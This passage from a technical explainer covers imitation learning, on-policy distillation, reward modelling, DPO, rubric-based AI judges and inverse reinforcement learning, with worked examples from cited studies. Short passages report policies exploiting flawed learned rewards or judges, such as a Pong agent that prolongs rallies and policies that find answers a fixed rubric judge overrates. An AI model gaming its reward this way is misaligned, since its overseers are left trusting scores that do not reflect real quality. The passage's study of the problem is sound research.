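Halving the regret takes twice as many demonstrations with a deterministic expert but four times as many with a stochastic one. If every decision earns points and the expert is stochastic, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with H². Questioning the expert doesn't remove this worst case, though the number grows only linearly with H if no single action changes the expected outcome by more than a fixed amount.

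A bigger problem arises when the learner's policy class does not include the expert's policy. This may explain the early game results. The kart's controller was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, so it probably could not reproduce a person's steering. In Mario, the expert was a planner that could see the game's internal state, which the learner could not.

Rohatgi and colleagues measured the distance between the learned policy's trajectories and the expert's, and compared it with the distance for the best policy in the class. Cloning with the log loss can multiply the best achievable error by a factor of order H or worse. A modified version keeps the factor to roughly H, but in general no objective that adds up losses token by token can do better, including those used in DAgger-like methods. Another estimator avoids the growth with H but takes too much computation to be practical.

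Experts can also make mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who takes a random action with probability η at each step, and a learner that tries to match the expert without these mistakes. A demonstration of H decisions contains no mistakes with probability (1 − η)^H, and the number of demonstrations that cloning needs grows roughly as the inverse of this probability. For H = 100, the mistakes multiply the data needed by about 3 if η is 1%, and by about 38,000 if η is 10%.

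Sriraman and colleagues proved that if the learner can ask the expert about the learner's own trajectories, the number of rounds needed grows at most with H². A mistake by the expert then spoils only one label instead of the rest of the trajectory. In their tests on modular addition and school mathematics, the interactive method did much better than cloning when the expert was noisy and about as well when it was not. The case for interaction is therefore strongest when the expert is unreliable or the policy can't fully copy the expert, which is common in practice.

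### On-policy distillation: DAgger for language models

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The ordinary version is SFT on answers the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher assesses every token. As in DAgger, the student therefore gets guidance on the situations it actually reaches.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, which the AI company published in October 2025, describes a simple version:

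1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token.
3. Each token yₜ receives the reward log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).
4. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of tokens with high rewards and lowers the probability of tokens with low ones.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the reward is log 0.1, or about −2.3. The negative of this reward, averaged over the student's answers, is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's choices are from the teacher's. It is zero when the two models behave identically.

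In one example, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began this line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed naturally from it.

Training with this feedback takes little compute because the teacher only has to process the answers, which is faster than generating them. A token's score never depends on later tokens, so a system can also score an answer as it is generated and stop early, as *Flash-OPD* (2026) proposes.

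Thinking Machines started with an eight-billion-parameter model that, after SFT on 400,000 prompts, scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% with about 77,000 more prompts. If SFT alone had kept improving at the same rate, it would have needed about two million prompts in total to reach 70%. By that extrapolation, on-policy distillation used about a ninth of the compute of SFT on existing answers, or about a thirtieth if the teacher also had to write the answers.

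The developers of Qwen3, a family of open models, had reported a similar saving. Their student reached 74.4% on the same problems after 1,800 hours of processor time, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 hours of reinforcement learning. But these figures leave out the processor time used to train the teacher. On-policy distillation copies a good strategy that another model has already learned. Developers can use it for a poorly defined task only if a model already does the task well and they can read that model's token probabilities, which a human expert can't supply.

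Developers have widely adopted on-policy distillation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained with it. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (November 2026) applies it earlier in training, with no rewards for correct answers.

But a stronger teacher isn't always a better one. Li and colleagues trained the same small student with each of two teachers of similar ability. One was a version of the student trained with reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The other was a larger and slightly stronger model from the same family, and the student did not improve at all. Li and colleagues concluded that the teacher must reason similarly to the student and know something the student has not learned. When the two models reasoned differently, starting with SFT on 200,000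 of the teacher's answers helped.

Long answers are also a problem. Li and colleagues had a teacher take over the student's answers partway through. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's continuation was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points more accurate. Training worked best with answers of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 or more. DAgger assumes that the expert knows what to do wherever the learner ends up, and the teacher's shrinking advantage suggests that this assumption holds less well as the learner wanders further.

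### What imitation gives cheaply, and where it stops

Imitation's main advantage is that it avoids exploration, the search for behaviour that works. Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, illustrates the problem with an agent that repeatedly chooses between left and right. After H choices there are 2^H possible outcomes, more than a million for H = 20. An agent learning by trial and error may have to search through many of them, while a demonstration shows it one that works.

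Cloning is also often much more stable than reinforcement learning, as Foster and colleagues note, since the data and the target both stay fixed. Demonstrations are therefore a sensible starting point for a task like the village house, where random key presses almost never produce a house, even if training finishes with another method.

An imitator usually does no better than its demonstrator. Every guarantee above compares the learner with an expert, so a perfect clone's zero regret means only that it does as well as the expert. Imitation can also lower a better model to its demonstrator's level. When Li and colleagues took a model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled its earlier version into it, the model fell back almost exactly to its earlier level.

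If an expert's mistakes are random slips, a learner can do better than the expert by learning what the expert does the rest of the time. Sriraman and colleagues' method aims to do this. It can't remove a habit that runs through all the expert's behaviour, because nothing in the data marks the habit as a mistake.

A student can also combine what it learns from different sources. Thinking Machines trained a model on the company's internal documents, which taught it their contents but made it worse at following instructions. The company then used the original model as a teacher to restore that skill. The final model scored 83% on following instructions, close to the teacher's 85%. On questions about the documents, it scored 41% to the teacher's 18%, because it had been trained on them and the teacher had not.

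A model can even teach itself if the copy acting as teacher has extra information, such as the solution to a problem. The student learns to act as the better-informed copy would. This works in some settings, but *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that models that reason at length got worse at long chains of reasoning when trained this way. The method also needs a source of good solutions, which a poorly defined task may not have.

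## Learning a reward from judgements and training against it

Unlike imitation, reward modelling isn't limited by the demonstrator's skill, but a second model has to learn the judges' standards before the policy can be trained against them.

### The loop from judgements to policy

The procedure in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* shows how the stages fit together for a model that summarises forum posts:

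1. Developers fine-tune a model on human-written summaries (SFT). This is the first policy.
2. For each post, they collect summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the SFT model, the human-written originals and some simpler baselines.
3. People see pairs of summaries of the same post and pick the better one.
4. A reward model, which reads a post and a summary and outputs a number, trains to predict those choices.
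5. The policy writes new summaries and trains by reinforcement learning to earn higher numbers. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.
6. The new policy supplies fresh summaries, and the cycle starts again at step 2.

Because the SFT model's summaries stay in the mix, the comparisons can also show whether the new policy has improved on imitation.

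Christiano and colleagues tested leaving out the last step by giving the reward model comparisons only from the beginning of training in the video game Pong. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally went on forever. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the policy maximised that part. In their full method, people made comparisons throughout training, at a rate that roughly halved each time the total training time doubled.

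### Turning choices into numbers

The reward model has to output a number, but its training data contain only choices. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the two. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

This is the two-option case of the noisy-choice formula used earlier for demonstrations and comparisons, with the person's reliability built into the scale of the rewards. If A and B have equal rewards, people prefer each half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they prefer A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, they prefer A 95% of the time. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

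Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log P(chosen ≻ rejected), summed over all the comparisons. If the model scores A 1 point above B, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks A and 1.31 when they pick B. In the second case, training narrows the gap between the scores.

Only differences between rewards affect these predictions. Adding 5 to the reward of every summary of a post would leave the predictions unchanged, so the data can't determine a unique reward. Zeng and colleagues point out that fixing the reward of one reference answer removes this ambiguity. Christiano and colleagues instead rescaled the rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

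In the robot and game tasks, people compared video clips, and the reward of a clip was the sum of the predicted rewards at each step. A clip in the robot tasks covered 15 to 60 steps, so one judgement helped set the reward for all of them. If a person called two clips equally good, the judgement counted half for each. If the person could not compare them, the program left the pair out of training.

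People also make mistakes, even when the difference is obvious. Under the plain formula, a wrong click on a pair with a reward difference of 10 would produce a loss of 10 and could distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, which caps the loss from any one answer at about 3.

They trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and averaged the results. The program generated ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people those on which the three models disagreed most. This was only a rough way to find informative pairs, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

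People gave more consistent answers when they compared clips than when they scored them, though scores would seem to provide more information. In the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced the people with a program that knew the exact reward of each clip, and predicting comparisons still worked much better than predicting scores. The size of the rewards varied so much that the scores were hard to fit. In the Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better.

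### How many comparisons the reward model needs

Standard statistics gives a rough answer for simple rewards. Suppose that a house's reward is a weighted sum of d features, such as how well its walls and its height match the neighbours'. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model is then an ordinary logistic regression. If each comparison varies one feature by one unit, and the n comparisons cover the features evenly, the standard error of each estimated weight is about

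√(d / [n · p · (1 − p)]),

where p is the probability that a judge picks the better house. With 10 features, 1,000 comparisons and p = 0.73, the error is about 0.23, which is small enough to detect a weight of 1. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Doubling the number of features takes twice as many for the same error.

Pairs in which one house is obviously better are a poor way to measure a weight. When judges pick the better house 99% of the time, reaching the same precision takes about 20 times as many comparisons as when they pick it 73% of the time, because an obvious choice shows which house is better but little about how much better.

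The formula requires the pairs to differ in every feature that matters. If every house that people judged had a roof, no number of comparisons would reveal how much they value roofs, and a policy could later leave the roof off without losing any reward. The judged attempts must therefore include the kinds of difference that the policy might produce during training. A neural network has no short list of features to check, so developers can't confirm this in advance and can only keep collecting comparisons of what the policy currently does.

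### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those that people have judged. If the policy moves far from them, the predicted reward can rise while the real quality falls. Developers therefore often charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the SFT model. For a prompt x and an answer y, training then maximises

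E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

Both averages are over answers that the policy generates. The divergence is the same one that on-policy distillation reduces, except that the reference policy replaces the teacher. λ is the penalty per unit of divergence.

This objective has an exact solution, which Zeng and colleagues take from economic models of people with a limited capacity to process information:

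π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, we can rearrange the solution to express r in terms of π\* and put it back into the objective, which becomes

λ · log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The policy can't change the first term. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when π matches π\*, so π\* gives the highest value.

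Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, the better one has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and λ is 0.5. The solution multiplies the better answer's probability by exp(1 / 0.5) = 7.39 and leaves the other's unchanged. After rescaling, the better answer has a probability of 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%.

Always giving the better answer would yield a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.35, for a total of 0.65. Giving it 88% of the time yields an average reward of 0.88 minus a penalty of 0.16, for a total of 0.72. With λ = 2, the probability of the better answer would rise only to 62%, and with λ = 0.1 it would be almost 100%.

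The starting policy also matters a lot. If the reference gives the better answer only 1% of the time, the same reward and λ of 0.5 raise it to just 7%. An answer the reference never gives stays at zero. This is another reason to begin with demonstrations, which can make good attempts common enough for a reward to strengthen.

Developers can't compute π\* directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹¹ different answers of 100 tokens. Reinforcement learning approaches π\* by sampling answers instead.

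### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution but avoids both the sum and the separate reward model. The derivation takes three steps.

First, solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ · log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ · log Z(x).

Second, subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = λ · log(π\*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − λ · log(π\*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)).

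Third, put this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and replace π\* with the policy in training, π. If people preferred A, the loss for that comparison is

−log σ( λ · log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − λ · log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Training on this loss makes the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, relative to the reference. The numbers in the two-answer example are consistent with each other. The policy with probabilities of 88% and 12% has λ · log(0.88 / 0.12) = 0.5 × 2 = 1, which implies a reward difference of 1 and a 73% preference.

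In practice, DPO looks much more like SFT than reinforcement learning. It needs recorded comparisons and a copy of the reference model, but it doesn't have to generate answers during training. Basic DPO also leaves out the step where people judge the new policy's answers.

The derivation shows that DPO and the full loop have the same best solution if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons cover the possible answers, and the policy can represent π\*. If the data is limited or the policy cannot represent π\*, they can produce different results.

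### What the first large experiments found

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested reward modelling on tasks that already had a score. They hid the score from the agent during training and used it only to measure the result. They then tried the method on three behaviours that had no score.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true score |
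| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Mixed: clear learning in most games, better than the true score in one, failure to pass the first level in another |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time, but changes in the background confused the agent |

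People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. When a program used the true score to make the comparisons instead, agents trained on a reward learned from 1,400 of them did slightly better on the robot tasks than agents trained on the score itself. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success, so the agents got useful feedback earlier.

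Human judges sometimes provided that kind of help too. In the racing game Enduro, an agent scores by overtaking, which it rarely manages by chance. The judges tended to favour any progress towards the car ahead, and an agent trained on their judgements did better than one trained on the score with a similar algorithm. In a task with a four-legged robot, judges were instructed to prefer clips where it was standing upright, and their feedback worked better than the program's.

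More often, human comparisons were somewhat less useful than the program's. In the Atari games, training on human comparisons often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer comparisons from the program. Human comparisons failed in Qbert, where short clips can be confusing to judge. Longer clips helped more per comparison but less per frame, so the researchers used the shortest clips that people could judge without spending most of their time working out what was happening.

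The backflip and the other two new behaviours are the closest to a poorly defined task, and nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip. But the evidence for these behaviours is weaker, because the researchers did the judging themselves and had no score to report, only videos of the results.

### Written criteria and AI judges

People can compare two short clips in a few seconds, but they take much longer to judge a short story or a page of medical advice, and a policy can produce thousands of these in a day. Developers have therefore started to replace most human labels with rubrics that a language model applies. People still decide what counts as good, but they write the criteria down once instead of expressing them through thousands of choices.

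*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential version called Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), which Gunjal and colleagues developed. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers. A judge, often a larger and stronger model than the policy, scores each answer between 0 and 1 against the whole rubric. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score, then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the adjustments are +0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2.

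In Motwani and colleagues' tests on short fiction, this approach worked at first and then stalled. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and had GPT-5.2 compare its stories with the original model's. The training score rose almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate levelled off early at around 55–65%. Its stories became more repetitive, and some contained stray words in other languages.

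The researchers give two reasons for the plateau. A single score for the whole rubric doesn't show which criteria an answer met, so it gives the policy little guidance on what to improve. The rubric also stays the same throughout training, which gives the policy time to find answers that the judge overrates. Once every answer in a group scores close to 1, their scores barely differ from the average, which leaves the policy little to learn from.

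### A rubric that grows during training

Rubric Curriculum RL changes both the judging and the rubric. The judge is a frozen copy of the model as it was before training, so the method needs neither a stronger model nor new human labels. It works like this:

1. The policy writes a group of G answers to a prompt. The experiments used groups of eight.
2. For one criterion at a time, the judge compares the answers in pairs. An answer's reward on that criterion is the share of the other G − 1 answers that it beats.
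3. The program combines the criteria in a weighted average. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.
4. The policy trains on the combined reward.
5. Every 100 steps, the program adds another criterion.

With five criteria, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and the other four have 1/8 each. The policy therefore gets a strong signal about the new criterion but still loses reward if it stops meeting the old ones.

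Motwani and colleagues trained models on single criteria, such as plot or character development, for 200 steps. The stories kept getting better on the chosen criterion, but after about step 100 this came at the expense of everything else, and their overall quality fell. They therefore chose to train for 100 steps.

With the growing rubric, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators then each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the original. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons. If each had preferred the trained model at that rate but chosen independently, all three would have agreed on only about 38%, so they were responding to real differences between the stories.

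The trained model also came closer to matching the performance of larger ones. On FictionBench, a set of story prompts, training raised its win rate against a version twice its size from 12.1% to 40.0%.

The same method worked on HealthBench, a test of health advice, with 13 general criteria and a new one every 50 steps. In the table, the fiction column shows how often the trained model's story beat the original model's, and the other columns show the gain in score. The consensus subset contains only criteria that several medical professionals confirmed.

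| How the program calculated the reward | FictionBench win rate | HealthBench gain | Consensus subset gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores (RaR) | 57.5% | 8.26% | 7.53% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise judging | 69.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Separate rubric for each question | not reported | 13.52% | 10.52% |
| Growing rubric, absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.40% | 23.87% |
| Growing rubric, pairwise judging | 73.9% | 14.60% | 25.38% |

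Judging in pairs produced most of the benefit for fiction, while adding criteria gradually produced nearly all of it for health advice. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of criterion. A judge can reliably score a single answer on whether it lists a treatment's side effects, because that is close to a factual question, but it is easier to decide whether a story has a clear plot by comparing it with another story. This explanation is plausible, though it rests on only two kinds of task.

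Not every result favoured the full method. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of three AI judges on another writing test, preferred the trained model's stories 59.2% of the time but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score than the original model's, 40.0 against 40.8. The win rate on that test also varied with the order of the criteria. With GPT-5.2 as judge, it ranged from 51.4% to 72.1% across three random orders, and the lowest figure is hardly better than no training.

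Adding a KL penalty cut the win rate on FictionBench to 50.5%, so the policy had to move well away from its starting point to write better stories. A changing rubric and pairwise judging may also protect against a flawed judge, but without keeping the policy close to that starting point.

Pairwise judging takes more computing. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so with 13 criteria the judge makes 364 comparisons per prompt if it sees each pair once per criterion. Sixteen answers would require 1,560. Motwani and colleagues suggest a tournament, which could recover nearly the same ranking from fewer comparisons.

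### When the judge can't tell good from bad

A model can improve by judging itself only if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having models choose the best of several stories they had written. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a random one more than half the time, and more often when there were more stories to choose from.

They also derived a formula for the gain. Suppose that a policy writes two answers and keeps the one that the judge prefers. The average improvement over keeping a random one is

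gain = average difference in quality × (judge's accuracy − 1/2),

where pairs with larger differences count for more in the accuracy. If two answers differ by 0.2 on average and the judge is right 70% of the time, the gain is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The gain disappears if the policy's answers all become equally good or if the judge starts guessing. If the judge is wrong more often than right, the gain is negative, and training makes the answers worse.

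Some tasks are already too hard for AI judges. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

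The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost all the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce. In the formula above, an accuracy of 77% gives 2.7 times the gain of 60%. The comparison is rough because *TASTE* counts every pair equally and uses the researchers' preferences as the measure of quality.

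Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

The test is hard for people too. The researchers' agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Discussion and leaving out judgements they were unsure of raised it to 68%, and requiring a large difference in scores brought it to 77%. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where the team also posted *TASTE*, objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

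The result also depends on what the model has to judge. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal followed the question.

Developers who want to replace people with an AI judge can run the same kind of check on their own task, by having people compare sampled pairs of the policy's attempts and counting how often the judge agrees. About 100 pairs are enough to find out whether a judge is far better than chance, but narrowing the margin of error to 5 percentage points either way takes nearly 400. The check needs repeating as the policy changes, because the judge may not stay accurate on later attempts.

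## Inferring the reward behind demonstrations

Reward modelling needs people to judge attempts while the policy trains. IRL instead infers a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations, which may already exist as recordings. It also needs a way to find out what each action leads to, such as a map or a simulator.

### Why infer a reward instead of copying the actions

IRL takes much more work than behaviour cloning, which gets a policy from the same recordings. Ng and Russell justified IRL by arguing that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

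Route-finding is a good example because drivers take different turns to reach each destination, but their preferences stay much the same. In a town with 1,000 road segments and three possible turns at the end of each, a table of rewards needs one number per turn, or 3,000 in all, while a table of policies needs 3,000 numbers for each of the 1,000 destinations, or 3 million. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, give this difference in size as a reason for learning rewards instead of policies.

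IRL also lets the policy practise during training. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) count this as an advantage over cloning, because a policy that encounters the results of its own mistakes can learn to recover from them.

### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

Suppose a driver has three routes to work and dislikes a difficult junction as much as w extra minutes of driving.

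| Route | Minutes | Difficult junctions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 20 | 4 | 20 + 4w |
| Main road | 25 | 1 | 25 + w |
| Country lane | 35 | 0 | 35 |

The driver always takes the main road. If the reward is minus the cost, the main road is better than the ring road when w is above 1.67 and better than the lane when w is below 10. Every value in between fits the recordings equally well. A reward of zero for everything fits them just as well, since all routes are then equally good.

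The exact value of w matters on other journeys. If a route through one difficult junction saves five minutes, a driver with w = 2 should take it, but one with w = 8 should not.

Some differences between rewards are harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the best route unchanged. So does adding a shaping term,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

for each move from situation s to situation s′. Φ can be any function that gives a number to each situation, and γ is the discount, a factor that reduces later rewards. Let γ be 1, and let Φ be 10 on a bridge and 0 everywhere else. The driver gains 10 points on reaching the bridge and loses 10 on leaving it, so crossing it changes nothing overall. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that, apart from rescaling, any other change to a reward may alter the best policy unless we know more about the environment.

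Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the harmful differences may appear only in situations nobody demonstrated. More recordings of the same commute would therefore not reveal them. Asking the driver to compare two options could settle the question, though it takes more mental effort than driving to work as usual.

Abbeel and Ng could match the expert without recovering the right reward because they assumed the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes and junctions. The average reward is then the same weighted sum of the average features. A policy whose average features match the expert's therefore earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

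To reuse the reward elsewhere, a program needs a rule for choosing among the candidates. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward that makes the demonstrated choice beat the next-best option by as much as possible, while keeping the rewards small. With the penalty for each minute fixed at 1, this gives w = 3.75, which makes the main road 6.25 minutes better than either alternative. The rule is sensible, but the recordings don't show that 3.75 is the driver's true value.

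### Maximum-entropy IRL

Real drivers vary. Suppose that out of ten trips, our driver takes the main road seven times, the ring road twice and the lane once. No value of w makes all three routes optimal. Maximum-entropy IRL handles this by treating better routes as more likely:

P(τ) = exp(θ · φ(τ)) / Σ exp(θ · φ(τ′)).

Here φ(τ) lists the feature totals of trajectory τ, θ lists their weights, and the sum covers every possible trajectory τ′. This is the noisy-choice formula again, except that the size of the weights now reflects the driver's reliability. Many probability distributions over trajectories have the same average features as the demonstrations. This formula gives the one with the highest entropy, so it assumes as little as possible beyond what the data show.

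Training adjusts θ to make the demonstrations as likely as possible. The gradient, which gives the direction of each adjustment, is

average features in the demonstrations − average features expected under the current θ.

The ten trips average 25 minutes and 1.5 difficult junctions. If both weights start at 0, the formula gives each route a probability of one third, so its averages are 26.7 minutes and 1.67 junctions. The gradient is therefore −1.7 for minutes and −0.17 for junctions, and both weights become negative. They stop changing when the formula's averages match those of the trips, at about −0.28 per minute and −0.89 per junction.

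A difficult junction is therefore as bad for the driver as 3.1 extra minutes of travel. The three trips by other routes made this estimate possible because they show how strongly the driver prefers the main road. Under this reward, the driver should accept one more difficult junction to save 3.5 minutes, but they should refuse under Ng and Russell's rule, which gives a value of 3.75 minutes.

When actions have uncertain results, the appropriate version of the method is maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. Gleave and Toyer show that also counting randomness in the world would favour actions with unpredictable and possibly risky outcomes. They also describe Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability to every reward that fits the data instead of settling on one. This represents the remaining uncertainty more faithfully, but by 2022 it had worked only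 in fairly simple environments.

The second half of the gradient, the expected features, takes the most computation. With three routes, it can be calculated in one line of arithmetic. But nobody can list every way of building a house in 7,800 decisions, so the program has to train a policy on the current reward and observe what it does.

### The adversarial form

The route example also depends on someone choosing the features. Adversarial methods use a neural network instead, called a discriminator, which learns to tell demonstrations from rollouts. The best-known are generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, and adversarial IRL (AIRL), by Fu, Luo and Levine. The basic procedure is:

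1. The policy produces rollouts.
2. The discriminator sees pairs of situations and actions from the demonstrations and the rollouts. It trains to output a number D close to 1 for the demonstrations and close to 0 for the rollouts.
3. The program converts D into a reward, for instance log D − log(1 − D).
4. The policy trains on this reward for a while by reinforcement learning.
5. The policy produces new rollouts, the discriminator trains again, and the cycle repeats until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart.

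An action with D = 0.9 earns a reward of 2.2, one with D = 0.5 earns 0, and one with D = 0.1 earns −2.2. If the agent builds in oak where people used sandstone, oak soon earns a low reward. Once the agent has switched to sandstone, the discriminator may use the windows instead to tell the agent's houses from people's.

We can write the whole procedure as a game between a policy π and a reward f:

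minimise over π, maximise over f: J(π_E, f) − J(π, f),

where π_E is the expert's policy and J is the average total reward. The reward player looks for the reward that puts the expert furthest ahead, and the policy player tries to close that gap. If no reward in the class can separate the two policies, the learner must also do as well as the expert under the true reward, provided that the class contains it.

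When GAIL succeeds completely, D is 0.5 everywhere and the reward is 0 everywhere. The developers have a good policy but no useful reward to take to another task, so GAIL is arguably closer to imitation. AIRL gives the discriminator a special form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The terms in h have exactly the form of a shaping term, so training can put the shaping into h and leave a reusable reward in g. This works only under certain conditions, one of which is that the true reward depends on the situation alone.

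### Why the inner loop needs so much practice

An IRL program has an outer loop that changes the reward and an inner loop that trains a policy on it. Each change can require a new search in the inner loop. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a tree of left and right turns where the expert always goes left. The learned reward may give a point for reaching the expert's endpoint and a spurious point for reaching another. The agent may have to search the whole tree to find that other endpoint.

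Swamy and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, standard IRL needs on the order of A^H interactions, where A is the number of actions, even to keep the shortfall from the expert below half of the best possible reward. GAIL trains the policy only a little at a time, but this doesn't avoid the problem. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) tracked the first 100,000 interactions of such training and found that the discriminator kept detecting new differences and shifting the reward as the policy improved.

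Much of this search is unnecessary, since the goal is only to match an expert whose trajectories are already on file.

### Starting practice where the expert has been

Swamy and colleagues address this by starting rollouts from situations in the demonstrations. One of their algorithms works backwards from the last decision. For the village house, it would first put the agent beside a nearly finished house and train only that decision. It would then start one step earlier and train the decision there, with the last one already trained, and so on back to the beginning. This way, the agent never has to reach a finished house by chance.

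For each decision, the number of interactions is at most of order

H³ · A² / ε² · log(|Π| · |F| / δ),

where ε is the error allowed in training, |Π| and |F| are the numbers of possible policies and rewards, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With two actions and 50 decisions, A^H is about 10¹⁵. If ε is 0.1, and we ignore the logarithm and constants, the new bound is 50 million per decision, or 2.5 billion altogether. With 20 decisions the comparison reverses, at about 1 million against 64 million, so the guarantee is valuable mainly for long tasks.

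However, errors can compound, because an agent that has practised only from the expert's situations may do badly once it drifts away from them. Its loss can grow with H², as in behaviour cloning. Even so, it can learn things that a clone can't. Swamy and colleagues describe a corridor with three rows, where the agent scores by staying out of the bottom row and the expert always walks along the middle. Suppose the policy for the second step slips down a row 10% of the time and the later policies go straight. A clone copies the expert's first step and, over 100 steps, loses 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 points on average. An agent that has practised with the later policies learns to move up first, so a slip only returns it to the middle.

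Their practical method, FILTER, mixes rollouts that begin in situations the expert visited with rollouts that begin at the normal start. Its loss is at most the smaller of ε₁H² and ε₂H, where ε₁ is the average training error from the expert's situations and ε₂ is the error from the normal start. But they could not prove that training on the mixture makes either error small.

With 25 demonstrations per task, FILTER did better than cloning and found good policies faster than a strong version of GAIL on four of five simulated tasks. Starting half the rollouts from situations the expert had been in worked best for walking, while starting all of them there was better in mazes. However, Swamy and colleagues made the agent take occasional random actions in the walking tasks, because plain cloning already matched the expert with that many demonstrations. These results are therefore evidence that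 IRL copes better with disturbances, but not that it is the better choice when cloning already works.

### Mixing demonstrations into the inner loop

FILTER needs a simulator that developers can set to any recorded situation, which is impossible for a robot in a real kitchen. Ren and colleagues looked for a way to avoid this. They proved that the inner loop only has to keep up with the expert on average, and need not find the best policy for each reward. After T rounds, the average policy π̄ satisfies

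J(π_E, r) − J(π̄, r) ≤ Reg_π / T + H · Reg_f / T.

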